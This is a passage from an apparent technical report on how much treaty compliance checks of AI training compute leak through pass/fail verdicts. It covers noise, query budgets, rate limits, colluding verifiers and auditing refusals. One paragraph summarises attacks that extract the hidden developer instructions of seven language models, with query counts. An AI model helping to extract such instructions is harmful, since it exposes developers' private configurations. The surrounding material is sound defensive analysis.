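This could suit compliance checks, since most of them should pass. Dwork and colleagues give a version for pass/fail questions, SparseValidate, which uses no noise. It stops after a fixed total number of questions or a fixed number of fails, whichever comes first. They limit what the verdicts can reveal by counting the possible patterns of passes and fails. A thousand unrestricted verdicts could form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. If the device stops after three fails, only about 167 million patterns are possible, so the verdicts can carry at most about 27 bits. This limit holds for any data and any questions, so it is one of the few results in the field that a treaty could use without changes.

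Twenty-seven bits is a small part of a model's weights, but a verifier needs only seven to place a training run in one of 128 bands. A budget for fails makes that search slower:

| Fails allowed | Questions needed to find one of 128 bands |
|---|---|
| No limit | 7 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 127 |

With a budget of one fail, the verifier has to start at the highest threshold and work down until the run fails. With three, it can make larger jumps and needs only two more questions than an ordinary binary search. A budget for fails therefore protects the size of a run only if the budget is very tight or the thresholds are fixed. But a hardware fault could use up a very tight budget and leave an honest verifier unable to ask anything.

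### The limit of about *n*² questions

If an analyst submits all the questions in advance, the number that can be answered accurately from *n* independent records grows exponentially with *n*. The number is much smaller if the questions are adaptive, meaning that each can depend on earlier answers. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves, under a standard computational hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can give valid answers to much more than *n*³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to about *n*². Known algorithms reach that number by adding noise, so the limit is more or less settled for independent records. Ignoring constants, 1,000 records can support about a million adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman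 add that an efficient system designed for the worst case might as well be differentially private, since nothing else would do much better.

The limit assumes that the answers include real randomness. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that without it, an analyst with unlimited computing power can force a serious error after about *n* log *n* questions. The analyst keeps a list of every dataset that fits the answers so far, works out what the system would reply for each one, and picks a question whose answer will eliminate a large share of them. This is again a kind of binary search, but over whole datasets. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a system without its own randomness can still answer about *n*² questions by extracting random-looking numbers from the data, but a compliance device that simply gives exact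 verdicts does not do this.

The limit also assumes that the records are independent. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, studied related records and allowed only "concentrated" queries, whose average on a fresh dataset would almost certainly be close to the true value. Even with this restriction, a system that protects the records by adding noise can answer only about *n* questions, compared with *n*² for independent records. In their proof, the dataset consists of a few values repeated many times, all determined by one hidden number. The attacker scores each candidate for that number by how well it matches the noisy answers, until the right one has clearly the highest score.

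A compute log is a lot like that dataset. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips shared a training run evenly for 60 days, which gives 1.2 million daily entries with nearly the same figure in each. The log can't safely answer a trillion questions, even though the square of 1.2 million is over a trillion, because a verifier that learns one entry has learned nearly all of them.

Many real schemes would be only partly adaptive. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) calls a series of questions *r*-round adaptive if the analyst submits them in *r* batches and sees a batch's answers only after submitting the whole batch. Blum and Hardt cite a method whose error is of order √(*r* log *k* / *n*), so the error grows much faster with the number of batches, *r*, than with the number of questions, *k*. Under a treaty that set twelve questions every January for five years, the verifier would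 ask 60 questions in five rounds.

### What carries over to a compute log

These guarantees protect the validity of conclusions. An analyst who studies a holdout wants to learn about a wider population, such as how accurate a model will be for new users, and a good mechanism reports that figure as accurately as it can. In a compliance check, the prover often wants to hide the equivalent figure. Five rounds of questions do almost no damage to the validity of a holdout, but three annual lists of twelve thresholds are enough for a verifier to determine the size of a training run to within about 0.3%.

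The same caution applies to random sampling. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that answers to adaptively chosen queries stay representative of the population if each query uses only a random subsample and outputs a few bits. Cankaya's checks on randomly chosen records roughly meet these conditions. But the result only concerns whether answers are representative, and such answers can still reveal a secret.

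The attacks apply to compliance checks much better than the guarantees do, because the attacks are about extracting records. A verifier that can ask freely about groups of jobs or chips could use the majority vote or the reconstruction attack directly. It would need a way to tell the records apart, and it would likely have one, since a treaty would probably require the prover to declare its chips.

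Differential privacy does bring secrecy into the field, but it protects something narrower than a prover might expect. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes the goal as publishing statistics about a dataset while protecting the individuals in it. The statistics are meant to be nearly accurate. As with the audits of decision-making algorithms, noise that hides one record barely changes a large total.

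In the example run, the total is 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each record is one chip's work for one day, and no chip can perform more than 10²⁰ operations a day, one record can change the total by at most 10²⁰ operations. The standard method sets the scale of the noise to this maximum divided by ε. At ε = 0.5, a fairly strong guarantee, the scale is 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about one part in 300,000 of the total. If the device spreads the same ε over ten questions, the noise on each is ten times larger, but still only about one part in 30,000. This noise would barely affect a verifier's binary search of the kind described earlier.

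That noise prevents the verifier from finding out whether one particular chip was idle on a particular day, even by comparing a query about 2,000 chips with one about 2,001. But the protection weakens quickly as more records are involved, because ε is multiplied by the number of records in the group. A classified job that ran on 500 chips for 30 days would take up 15,000 records, so ε = 0.5 would become 7,500, which provides no protection.

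Under differential privacy, the parties could instead treat the whole log as one record, which would hide the total. But 20,000 chips could perform up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, so at ε = 0.5 the noise would have a scale of 2.4 × 10²⁶. That is more than twice the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁶, and with that much noise a verifier could barely distinguish a run at half the ceiling from one just over it.

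## Whether randomised answers protect the secret without spoiling the verdict

A compliance device releases only a pass or a fail, so its designers can choose where to add randomness. The device could work out the true verdict and sometimes report the opposite. It could add new noise to the measured total for each query, then compare the result with the threshold. Or it could add noise once, when the run ends, and use that noisy total to answer every later query.

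### Reporting the wrong verdict on purpose

The idea of flipping answers comes from survey research. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) describes a method Warner proposed in 1965 for asking people embarrassing questions. Each respondent privately spins a spinner that points either to a question, such as one about marital infidelity, or to its opposite. The respondent answers truthfully but doesn't reveal which question came up, so a "yes" proves nothing about that person.

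This method, randomised response, suits surveys because researchers want only an average. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) gives an example in which each answer is true with probability 3/4. Out of 1,000 people, about 250 would say yes if nobody had the trait, and about 750 if everybody did. If 300 say yes, about 10% probably have the trait.

In a compliance check, the device would flip each verdict with some probability *p*. A run that broke the limit would then fail with probability 1 − *p*, and a compliant run with probability *p*. A fail is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely for a run that broke the limit as for a compliant one. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that the privacy parameter ε is the logarithm of this ratio, ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). At *p* = 0.1 the ratio is 9 and ε is about 2.2. At *p* = 0.25 the ratio is 3 and ε is about 1.1.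 To reach ε = 0.5, the device would have to give the wrong verdict 38% of the time.

Flipping protects the whole log, including the run's total, while noise that hides one chip's work for one day does not. But a verifier may be able to ask again, whereas a survey respondent answers only once. If the device makes a new random choice each time, the ratios multiply. After ten verdicts at *p* = 0.1, the combined ratio can reach 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which gives no protection.

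### How little flipping slows a search

The simplest way around random flips is to repeat each question and take a majority vote. At *p* = 0.1, the majority of five verdicts is wrong less than 1% of the time. A verifier who wants to place a run in one of 128 bands needs seven correct answers, so it could ask each question five times, 35 in total, and find the right band about 94% of the time. If the device flipped only 1% of verdicts, the verifier could ask each of the seven questions once and still find the right band 93% of the time.

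A better search never discards a doubtful answer or relies on it completely:

1. The verifier gives all 128 bands equal weight.
2. It asks about the threshold that divides the total weight most evenly.
3. If the answer is a pass and *p* = 0.1, it multiplies the weights below the threshold by 1.8 and those above it by 0.2. After a fail, it does the opposite.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and repeats the process until a single band has, for example, 95% of the weight.

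*Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) proved that a search based on such weights can find one of *n* values in about log₂ *n* / (1 − H(*p*)) questions, plus smaller terms that depend on how sure the searcher wants to be. H(*p*) is the binary entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which measures the uncertainty that the flips add to each answer. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) explains the formula by comparing the hidden value to a message and each question to one use of a noisy telephone line. A line that flips a fraction *p* of its bits can carry at most 1 − H(*p*) bits of information per use, which is 0.53 bits at *p* = 0.1 and 0.19 at *p* = 0.25.

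Noise therefore multiplies the number of questions an ideal searcher needs by 1/(1 − H(*p*)), which is about 1.9 at *p* = 0.1 and 5.3 at *p* = 0.25. A lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) confirms that no search can do much better. For a short search, the extra questions needed for confidence also matter. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) quotes a formula by Burnashev and Zigangirov that includes them. The last column below uses this formula to give the average number of questions for a searcher who wants to be 95% sure of the right band out of 128. The voting column is for about 94%.

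| Chance of a flip | ε per verdict | Cost factor | Questions with majority votes | Average questions with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 35 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 133 | 68 |
| 0.38 | 0.5 | 23 | about 620 | about 280 |

Even in the last row, where the verdicts are not much better than coin tosses, the verifier would need less than a year at one question a day. An automated system could ask that many questions in minutes.

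In Sun and Zhou's January 2026 paper, which also covers noisy answers, "privacy" instead means protecting the questioner from the kind of eavesdropper described earlier, who sees only the questions. Their procedure first finds roughly where the target is, using questions that don't depend on earlier answers. It then copies every later question into all the other parts of the range, so that the eavesdropper can't tell which part contains the target. A verifier could use this to hide its findings from third countries. The prover would gain nothing, because it is the oracle in this model, and the noise in its answers is an obstacle for the questioner to overcome.

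### A hundred false failures

The flips that barely slow down a spy would cause serious trouble for an honest verifier. At *p* = 0.1, a facility that always complies will fail about 100 of every 1,000 checks a year. Even if one check in every 1,000 covered a real violation, fewer than 1% of the fails would come from real violations.

The noise gives honest and dishonest provers the same deniability, so a state that had cheated could blame a fail on it. A hostile verifier would receive about two fails a week and could use them as a pretext to demand inspections. The parties could agree in advance to ignore isolated fails, but then they would need a rule for how many fails justify an accusation, and any such rule amounts to averaging the verdicts.

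Averaging would make the verdict reliable. If each check used the majority of 13 verdicts, a compliant facility would fail only about once in 10,000 checks, or once every ten years. However, a verifier with permission to ask 13 times could also average out the noise at other thresholds. With 91 questions, it could place a run in one of 128 bands and would almost certainly be right. A spying verifier can therefore remove the noise in the same way as an honest one.

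The device could instead flip only fails, so that a compliant run always passes and no honest state is falsely accused. A cheat would escape a given check 10% of the time, which might be acceptable if checks were frequent. But flipping only fails would protect secrets even less, because the verifier would know for certain from a single fail that the total was above the threshold. An ideal searcher would need only about 1.3 times as many questions as with exact answers.

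### Adding fresh noise to the total

Noise in the measurement causes fewer false alarms, because it mostly affects runs close to the threshold. If the device adds noise with a standard deviation of 10²⁵ before each comparison, the verdict on the earlier examples' run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations is wrong about once in 30,000 times at the ceiling of 10²⁶, four standard deviations away. It is wrong 16% of the time at a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ and half the time at 6 × 10²⁵.

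Gretta and Price study searches of this kind, in which answers become less reliable as the searcher nears the target. One example is finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, since doses close to the right one are hard to tell apart. In their experiments with a billion possible values, an ordinary binary search that repeated each question needed 2.3 times as many samples as their method.

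In the compliance example, the verifier would look for the threshold at which passes and fails are equally common. It could quickly narrow the range to about the width of the noise. After that, each further digit would take 100 times as many questions, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. About 160 questions near the right threshold would determine the total to within about 10²⁴ operations, and about 16,000 would determine it to within about 10²³. A rate limit of one question a day would make the 16,000-question search impractical, but not the 160-question one.

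If the threshold is fixed, fresh noise can reveal more than no noise at all. For example, a compliant run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations might be one standard deviation of the noise below the ceiling of 10²⁶. An exact device would pass it every time, so 400 checks would reveal only that the total is below the ceiling. The noisy device would fail it about 63 times in 400. A verifier that knew the size of the noise could work out from this failure rate that the total was probably between 8.9 and 9.1 × 10²⁵. Flipping verdicts with a constant probability avoids this, because the failure rate is the same for every compliant run, however close it is to the ceiling.

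### Why accuracy and secrecy conflict

Suppose a device gives reliable verdicts whenever the threshold is more than some distance *a* from the true value, and the verifier may choose any threshold. Then an ordinary binary search will find the true value to within about *a*.

When the verifier asks about a threshold further than *a* from the true value, the answer is correct and the search moves in the right direction. The search can go wrong only at a threshold within *a* of the true value. If it then continues on the wrong side, any later answers about thresholds further than *a* from the true value are correct and move it back towards where it went wrong. The final range therefore always contains a point within *a* of the true value.

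If the parties require correct verdicts for any run more than 5% away from the threshold, the ten-question search described earlier ends within about 5% of the true total. If the verdicts outside that margin are only 99% reliable, the search still gets that close at least 90% of the time. These results hold however the device produces its errors, so a cleverer kind of noise doesn't help.

If the verifier can choose any threshold, making the verdicts more precise always reveals more of the prover's secret. To hide the size of the example run to within a factor of two, the prover would need unreliable verdicts for every threshold from 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶. That range includes the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁶, so the device could not reliably check compliance.

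The conflict largely disappears if the treaty fixes the threshold, along with the dates and chips that each check covers. An exact verdict at that threshold then reveals only whether the run complied, which the verifier is entitled to know, so the case against adding noise is much stronger than the case for it.

### The precedent of watermark detectors

Engineers tried randomised verdicts in the 1990s to protect copyrighted images and video. An invisible watermark identified a file as protected, and a detector in the user's equipment reported only whether it found the watermark. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) pointed out that an attacker could learn up to one bit about the watermark from each trial of the detector. They proposed a method they expected to reduce this leakage by orders of magnitude.

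*Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, a patent by Linnartz, Maes and colleagues that is owned by Philips, describes a watermark detector that randomises its answer in borderline cases. The detector measures the watermark's strength and always reports a watermark above an upper threshold and never below a lower one. It answers at random between the two, preferably with a probability of reporting a watermark that rises smoothly with the measured strength. An attacker who probes the boundary therefore gets less reliable information from each trial.

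A treaty could copy this design, which puts all the errors below the upper threshold. Runs above 10²⁶ operations would always fail, runs below 8 × 10²⁵ would always pass, and runs in between would get a random verdict. A prover could avoid false alarms by staying below 8 × 10²⁵. But if the verifier could move both thresholds together, the binary search would still find the total to within about the width of the random zone.

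Later results were less favourable to randomness. In *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2009) developed a general way to attack a randomised detector by reducing it to an equivalent deterministic one. They concluded that the randomised detector has the same weaknesses as the deterministic version and is somewhat less accurate.

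In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, the same researchers calculated what a designer could gain by changing the detector's formula instead. They measured reliability by how quickly errors become rarer as the image grows. In their example, reducing this rate by less than 1% cut the information in each of the attacker's measurements by 62%, so the attacker would need roughly two and a half times as many. Reducing the rate by 6% cut the information by 87%, so the attacker would need roughly eight times as many.

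Randomising the answers would probably work less well for a compliance device than for a watermark detector. A watermark detector combines evidence from a whole image, while an attacker wants to learn the mark on each part of it, so a designer can protect the parts with little effect on the overall verdict. When a compliance device compares a run's total with a threshold, that total is both the secret and the evidence, so noise that hides it also makes the verdict less reliable.

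### Drawing the noise once

The Philips patent includes a version with an early form of persistent noise. It calculates its random number from the image, so the same image always gets the same answer, and an attacker who resubmits it learns nothing new.

A compliance device could do something similar when a run ends. For the run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, it might draw a random error of +4 × 10²⁴, store the noisy total of 6.4 × 10²⁵, and use that figure for every later comparison. A binary search would find the noisy total, but further questions would reveal nothing more about the true one. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10²⁵, the verifier could conclude only that the true total was probably between 5.4 × 10²⁵ and 7.4 × 10²⁵. If the device instead drew fresh noise of the same size for each answer, the verifier could keep improving its estimate for as long as it could ask questions.

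In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (November 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues measured this difference in another setting. Small firms often ask cloud-based language models for advice about prices and costs, and some tools disguise the numbers before sending them. Li and colleagues created synthetic firms whose true figures they knew, then simulated a cloud provider that knew how the disguise worked, had typical prices for each sector, and could tell which questions came from the same firm. The attack succeeded if the provider estimated a product's profit margin to within five percentage points.

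One disguise replaced the numbers with random ones in the same order. When it used a fresh secret for each of 16 questions, the attacker's success rate rose from 25.0% after the first question to 59.4% after the last. The researchers then compared fresh and reused secrets using an attacker that could combine all the numbers shown under one secret. Its success rate rose from 23.9% to 53.9% with fresh secrets, but only from 23.9% to 24.4% with a single reused secret. A different attacker's success rate rose from 24.4% to 30.0% against the reused secret, which could be due to chance.

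Li and colleagues also proved why reuse helps. If the values stay the same and the firm decides in advance which ones to show, all the disguised answers together reveal no more than one complete view of the disguised values. That view may still reveal too much. For example, a disguise that multiplies every price and cost by the same secret number exposes the profit margin at the first question, whether or not the firm reuses that number.

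The comparison with compliance checks is imperfect, because the cloud provider saw disguised numbers instead of verdicts, and the firms were synthetic. But the proof's reasoning still applies well to a finished run. If the device answers every question from one stored noisy total, a verifier that knew this total could predict every answer. The answers therefore can't reveal more than the noisy total does, even if the verifier chooses each question based on earlier answers.

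An unfinished run is harder to protect. Suppose the device draws new noise for the running total each evening. If the verifier can find all 60 noisy totals by binary search and knows the cluster works at a steady speed, it could fit a line through them and reduce the error in the final total from 10²⁵ operations to about 2.2 × 10²⁴. To prevent this, the device would have to use one draw of noise for the whole run. Li and colleagues found that most disguises with fresh secrets still leaked when the firms' figures changed by up to 5% between questions, but they didn't test reused secrets on changing figures.

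Persistent noise also makes mistakes permanent. A compliant run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations could draw an error of +1.2 × 10²⁵ and fail the check at the ceiling every time. With fresh noise, the prover could show that it had complied by asking for more tests, but with persistent noise it would need an inspection or some other way to show the true total. The treaty would have to provide for such an appeal, which would reveal the secret that the noise was meant to protect.

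### When the verifier rephrases the question

Persistent noise works only if the device ties each random flip to the record being queried, so that questions about the same thing get the same flip. If the flip depended on the exact wording of the query, a verifier could ask about thresholds of 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02 × 10²⁵ and get three independent flips.

Diffix, the commercial database system mentioned earlier, shows how hard this is to get right. Its "sticky" noise depended partly on the text of each condition in a query and partly on the set of people the query selected. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) got around this protection by asking logically equivalent questions in different forms, each of which produced a new sample of noise. A verifier that knew all the chips were installed after 2020 could do the same by adding an irrelevant condition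 such as "on chips installed after 2020".

In tests on four real datasets, the attack inferred a private attribute for at least 93% of the people, with an accuracy of 93.3% to 97.1%. It took a median of 304 queries per person. An optimised version needed at most 32 queries and was 91.7% accurate, but it worked on only 55.4% of the people. The noise depended on who was in the selected group, so the attack also used changes in the noise to help infer whether the target was in that group.

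*Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version with a much more restricted query language, so users can't write the same query in different ways. If different conditions still select the same people, one layer of the noise stays the same, and averaging can't remove that layer.

However, tying the noise to the selected group doesn't always protect the secret. The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets the public query census data through a tool called TableBuilder, which adds the same noise whenever two queries cover the same people. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes an attack that averages the results of queries about different groups with the same true answer. On synthetic data, the attack removed noise of up to ±2 from the counts for more than 100 values, using about 400 queries per value.

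A compute log would be easy to attack this way. If 20,000 chips share a run evenly, the verifier can pick a different set of 10,000 chips for each question. Every set has done half of the work, but the device would treat each as new and draw fresh noise. Asghar and Kaafar considered several defences and judged it soundest to increase the noise with the number of queries. To set the right amount of noise at the start, the parties would need to know how many questions the verifier will be able to ask.

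## Whether query budgets and rate limits hold

A query budget would set the number of answers over which the noise has to protect secrets. It can also protect some secrets without noise, and how well it does so depends on how long the secret is and who counts the queries.

### What a budget guarantees

If a device can give *A* possible answers to each question and the verifier asks *K* questions, there are *A*ᴷ possible sequences of answers. A sequence carries at most *K* log₂ *A* bits, however cleverly the verifier picks each question. Rowstron's figure of 80 bits per session comes from 40 questions with four possible answers each.

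Suppose a spying verifier has a strategy that finds a secret after 40 such questions. It could instead make up all 40 answers at random and follow the same strategy without asking anything. The made-up answers would match the real ones about once in 2⁸⁰ attempts, so 40 real answers can make a correct guess at most 2⁸⁰ times as likely as it would be without them. A random 256-bit key would still be practically impossible to guess.

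The same reasoning doesn't protect a training run's total if it has only 90 equally likely values, because 2⁸⁰ is far more than 90. A cap of three yes/no questions would limit the verifier's chance of naming the right value to 8 in 90, or about 9%. A cap of six would allow up to 71%.

The formula covers only the answers, not their timing. If the verifier could distinguish 16 response times, each response could reveal four more bits, and a session could release 240 bits instead of 80. Rowstron suggests making every response take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. At that speed, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

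*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) gives a lower bound on the number of questions an attacker needs to learn a secret. If the secret has *M* equally likely values and the attacker accepts a failure rate of ε, the attacker needs at least ((1 − ε) log₂ *M* − 1) / *I* questions, where *I* is the most information one answer can carry, in bits. With ε at 5% and two bits per answer, a 256-bit key needs at least 122 questions, or just over three of Rowstron's sessions. Placing a run in one of 128 bands needs at least six yes/no questions, and binary search takes seven.

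The simpler main formula, log₂(1/ε) / *I*, doesn't work for exact verdicts. It gives a figure of about seven questions to learn a one-bit secret with 99% confidence, when one exact answer is enough.

Kaneko and Baldwin also attacked seven language models, trying for example to extract the hidden instructions that developers give them. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's replies, about a hundred when they also saw word probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's written reasoning. For attackers who adapted their questions, doubling the information in each response roughly halved the number of queries needed. A cap on queries therefore does little to limit what a verifier learns unless it also fixes what the verifier sees in each response.

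### Which secrets fit inside a session

The 80-bit limit applies only within a single session, so four sessions could reveal up to 320 bits. That could be enough to extract a 256-bit key if the key were in the files and nothing else stopped the questions.

In practice, three sessions might be enough. They could reveal 240 bits of a 256-bit secret, and a computer could try the remaining 65,536 possibilities almost instantly. But to get two bits from each answer, the verifier would have to persuade the auditor to use "unsure" and "error" as code words. With plain true/false answers, the verifier would learn 40 bits per session, so five sessions would leave 56 bits unknown. Those could also be found by trying every possibility, as researchers were already doing with 56-bit keys in the 1990s.

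The table assumes exact yes/no answers, questions that always halve the possibilities, and no guessing at the end:

| Secret | Questions needed | Sessions of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a laboratory uses a certain training method | 1 | 1 |
| A run's total, as one of 128 bands | 7 | 1 |
| An eight-letter code name | 38 | 1 |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 7 |
| A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters | 8 trillion | 200 billion |

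A cap would therefore protect model weights even if the parties set it far too high, but it would barely protect the short facts in the top rows.

### A lifetime cap or a rate limit

A rate limit has no total, so the number of answers keeps growing for as long as the treaty lasts:

| Limit | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions in total | 40 | 40 | 40 |
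| One a month | 12 | 60 | 120 |
| One a week | 52 | 260 | 520 |
| One a day | 365 | 1,825 | 3,650 |

A verifier that asks one question a week could extract a 256-bit key in just under five years. If it asked one a month, it would need more than 21 years, but it could still place a training run in one of 128 bands within seven months.

A rate limit is therefore useful mainly for secrets that lose their value. If a prover replaces a key every year, a verifier that can ask twelve yes/no questions a year learns at most 12 bits of each key. The size of a training run might matter to competitors for a year or two, so a limit of one question a month would be far too loose. Details of a weapons simulation could stay sensitive for decades, and no practical rate limit would protect them for that long.

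A lifetime cap protects old secrets better but makes a long treaty hard to verify. Forty questions over ten years averages four a year, and a verifier with an urgent suspicion might use all forty in a week. The parties could instead give each new training run its own small lifetime cap, so that the verifier can ask about new runs without getting more questions about old ones. The verifier could still combine what it learns from similar runs, as in the earlier example of monthly runs on the same cluster.

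### Who keeps the count

A verifier has reason to make the counter miss questions or reset to zero, while a prover with something to hide has reason to make it overcount, so that the verifier runs out of questions early. Storing the count in one device's memory is a poor safeguard against either, since a power failure might erase it and an old backup might restore an earlier value.

In Rowstron's protocol, the signatures on each question and answer also cover a running number, which makes it hard to dispute how many questions were asked. In Cankaya's design, the prover also sees every output, so it can count the verdicts itself.

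Neither arrangement limits the total number of questions across sessions. Rowstron's auditor keeps no memory between sessions, so that malicious instructions planted in one audit can't affect another. It therefore has no record of the 40 questions the same verifier may have asked yesterday. The prover has to keep count, and can refuse to issue another ticket. If a treaty obliged the prover to issue tickets, the limit would have to be written into the treaty.

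The query count also has to cover all the chips together. Suppose each of the 20,000 chips in the earlier example answers only one question about its own work. If the chips shared a run evenly, the verifier could ask seven of them about seven different thresholds and find the run's band without any chip exceeding its limit. The budget should therefore limit the total number of questions about a run's records, whichever chips answer them.

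### Verifiers that pool their answers

Verifiers who cooperate can pool their separate query allowances, much as one verifier can pool queries across several chips. If verdicts are exact, ten verifiers with 40 queries each have 400 in total. Noisy verdicts reduce the benefit of pooling, and *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) calculates by how much.

In this setting, a commercial service uses a language model that looks up documents in a customer's private index before it answers. The service scores the documents for relevance, adds noise to the scores, and picks the highest. It guarantees each account a certain level of differential privacy, but many accounts may search the same index and share what they find.

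Burnat proved that *k* colluding accounts raise the privacy parameter ε by a factor of about √*k*. If ε is 1 for each account, it is about 3.16 for ten accounts and 7.07 for fifty. Averaging *k* times as many answers reduces the error only by a factor of √*k*, so the attackers gain less than they would from exact answers. By the same arithmetic, if a budget of ε = 1 reset every month and the records stayed the same, ε would reach about 6 after three years.

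In simulations, attackers tried to tell whether an index contained a particular document. With ε at 4 per account and direct access to the noisy scores, they were right 53% of the time using one account and 64% using twenty, close to what the theory predicted. In a more realistic test, with a million text passages and only the top five results visible, attackers using twenty accounts were right only 54% of the time, even with weaker privacy settings. So the formula may greatly overstate the danger when the service hides the scores, but a compliance check has to reveal its verdict, because that is the answer the verifier wants.

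To check such a service, Burnat proposes that the provider declare the largest number of accounts it expects to collude and calculate the total leakage as if that many did. Every query would go into an append-only ledger, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Each account would also get a signed receipt, so an honest user could prove it if the provider left a query out.

Burnat's system also tries to detect coalitions of accounts by looking for similar questions. It caught every coalition in 2,400 trials and raised a false alarm in 4% of trials with no coalition. But all the coalitions in those trials asked similar questions, and Burnat acknowledges that colluders who varied their questions could escape detection.

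A treaty body would have an easier task because it knows how many verifiers there are and can assume they all share their answers. Ten verifiers with a joint ε of 1 would each get about 0.32. With exact verdicts and a joint cap of 40, they would each get four questions, which might be too few for an honest state. They could learn more from the same budget if all ten received every verdict, because none would need to repeat another's question.

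### Charging everything to one ledger

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, built a shared budget of this kind for a different purpose. AI agents that book flights or fill in forms send personal details to many outside companies, which could combine them. OCELOT stands between the agent and these recipients:

1. A language model examines each message and marks the sensitive parts.
2. A separate program with fixed rules looks up how many bits each part could reveal. It charges more if it has less reason to trust the recipient.
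3. If the message fits the remaining budget, the program sends it and adds a signed entry to the ledger. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can quietly delete a charge.
4. If the message doesn't fit, the program tries a less detailed version, such as an age range instead of a date of birth. If nothing fits, it blocks the message or asks the user.

OCELOT never exceeded its budget in 22,585 test runs. A rival monitor that estimated leakage but did not cap the total exceeded a limit of four bits in 52.6% of runs. When Xie and Li added a ledger to it, the share fell to 7.2%. The remaining overruns happened because the monitor sometimes underestimated how much a message revealed.

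The perfect record follows from the arithmetic, since the program never approves a charge larger than the remaining budget. The record shows that the ledger works, but the charges could still be too low. Xie and Li set the charges by having language models guess the secrets, then tested them against stronger models. The charge covered the actual leakage in 92.1% of cases, short of their 95% target. Setting charges is easier for a compliance device because an exact yes/no verdict can't carry more than one bit.

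Collusion still helped the attackers. A single recipient identified the secret 1.2% of the time, four colluding recipients did so 6.8% of the time, and eight did so 11.9% of the time. Against the four rival systems that kept no running total, four colluding recipients succeeded 34% to 72% of the time. A shared ledger can limit what colluding recipients learn together, but they may still learn something useful within that limit.

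### When a check fails to run

Hardware faults complicate the count because a missing verdict can also reveal information. Cankaya would budget one bit for each deliberate fault but leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be tolerable, if any.

One bit per fault may be too low an estimate. Suppose one of the verifier's auditing machines has seen a secret and can disrupt one of 1,000 checks. Its choice of check can reveal almost 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possibilities, including no fault. With a million checks a day, a single fault can reveal about 20 bits. The machines could prevent this by releasing results once a day, with a single signal showing whether any fault occurred. Faults could then leak at most one bit a day in total.

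Query budgets also need a rule for retries. If failed attempts don't count, a verifier that can cause faults can get answers without using its budget. If every attempt counts, a prover can waste the verifier's budget by interrupting the power. Rowstron counts "error" as one of the four answers, which protects the prover but still lets it waste the budget this way. A device could instead retry a fixed number of times without reporting each failure, then give its answer at a set time. The verifier would then learn about failures only if every attempt failed.

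### When a refusal is an answer

A device with a query budget has to refuse some questions. A refusal reveals nothing new if it depends only on how many questions have been asked, because the verifier already knows that number. But it can leak the secret if it also depends on the secret.

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers and must not reveal any of them exactly. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. If the largest were more than 5, the answer wouldn't determine any of the three numbers, so the database would have given it. The refusal therefore shows that all three are 5.

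A compliance device could make the same mistake. Suppose the verifier knows that a run used between 2 and 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the device is programmed to keep the verifier from narrowing that range to less than a factor of two. The verifier asks whether the total is under 3 × 10²⁵. A fail would leave a range of 3 to 8 × 10²⁵, which is allowed, but a pass would leave 2 to 3 × 10²⁵, which is too narrow. If the device refuses to answer only when the true answer is a pass, the verifier can infer from a refusal that the total is under 3 × 10²⁵.

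In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The device decides whether to answer a question based only on that question and the earlier questions and answers. It refuses if any possible answer would reveal too much, even if that answer isn't the true one. As Shmatikov explains, someone with no access to the secret could reproduce the decision, so the decision can't reveal anything about the secret.

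In the example, the device would refuse the question about 3 × 10²⁵ whatever the true total was. It would allow a question about 4 × 10²⁵, because either answer would leave a range whose upper end is exactly twice its lower end. It would then refuse any question about a threshold inside the remaining range. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a mechanism with the same aim that handles several types of query together, including sums, maximums and minimums.

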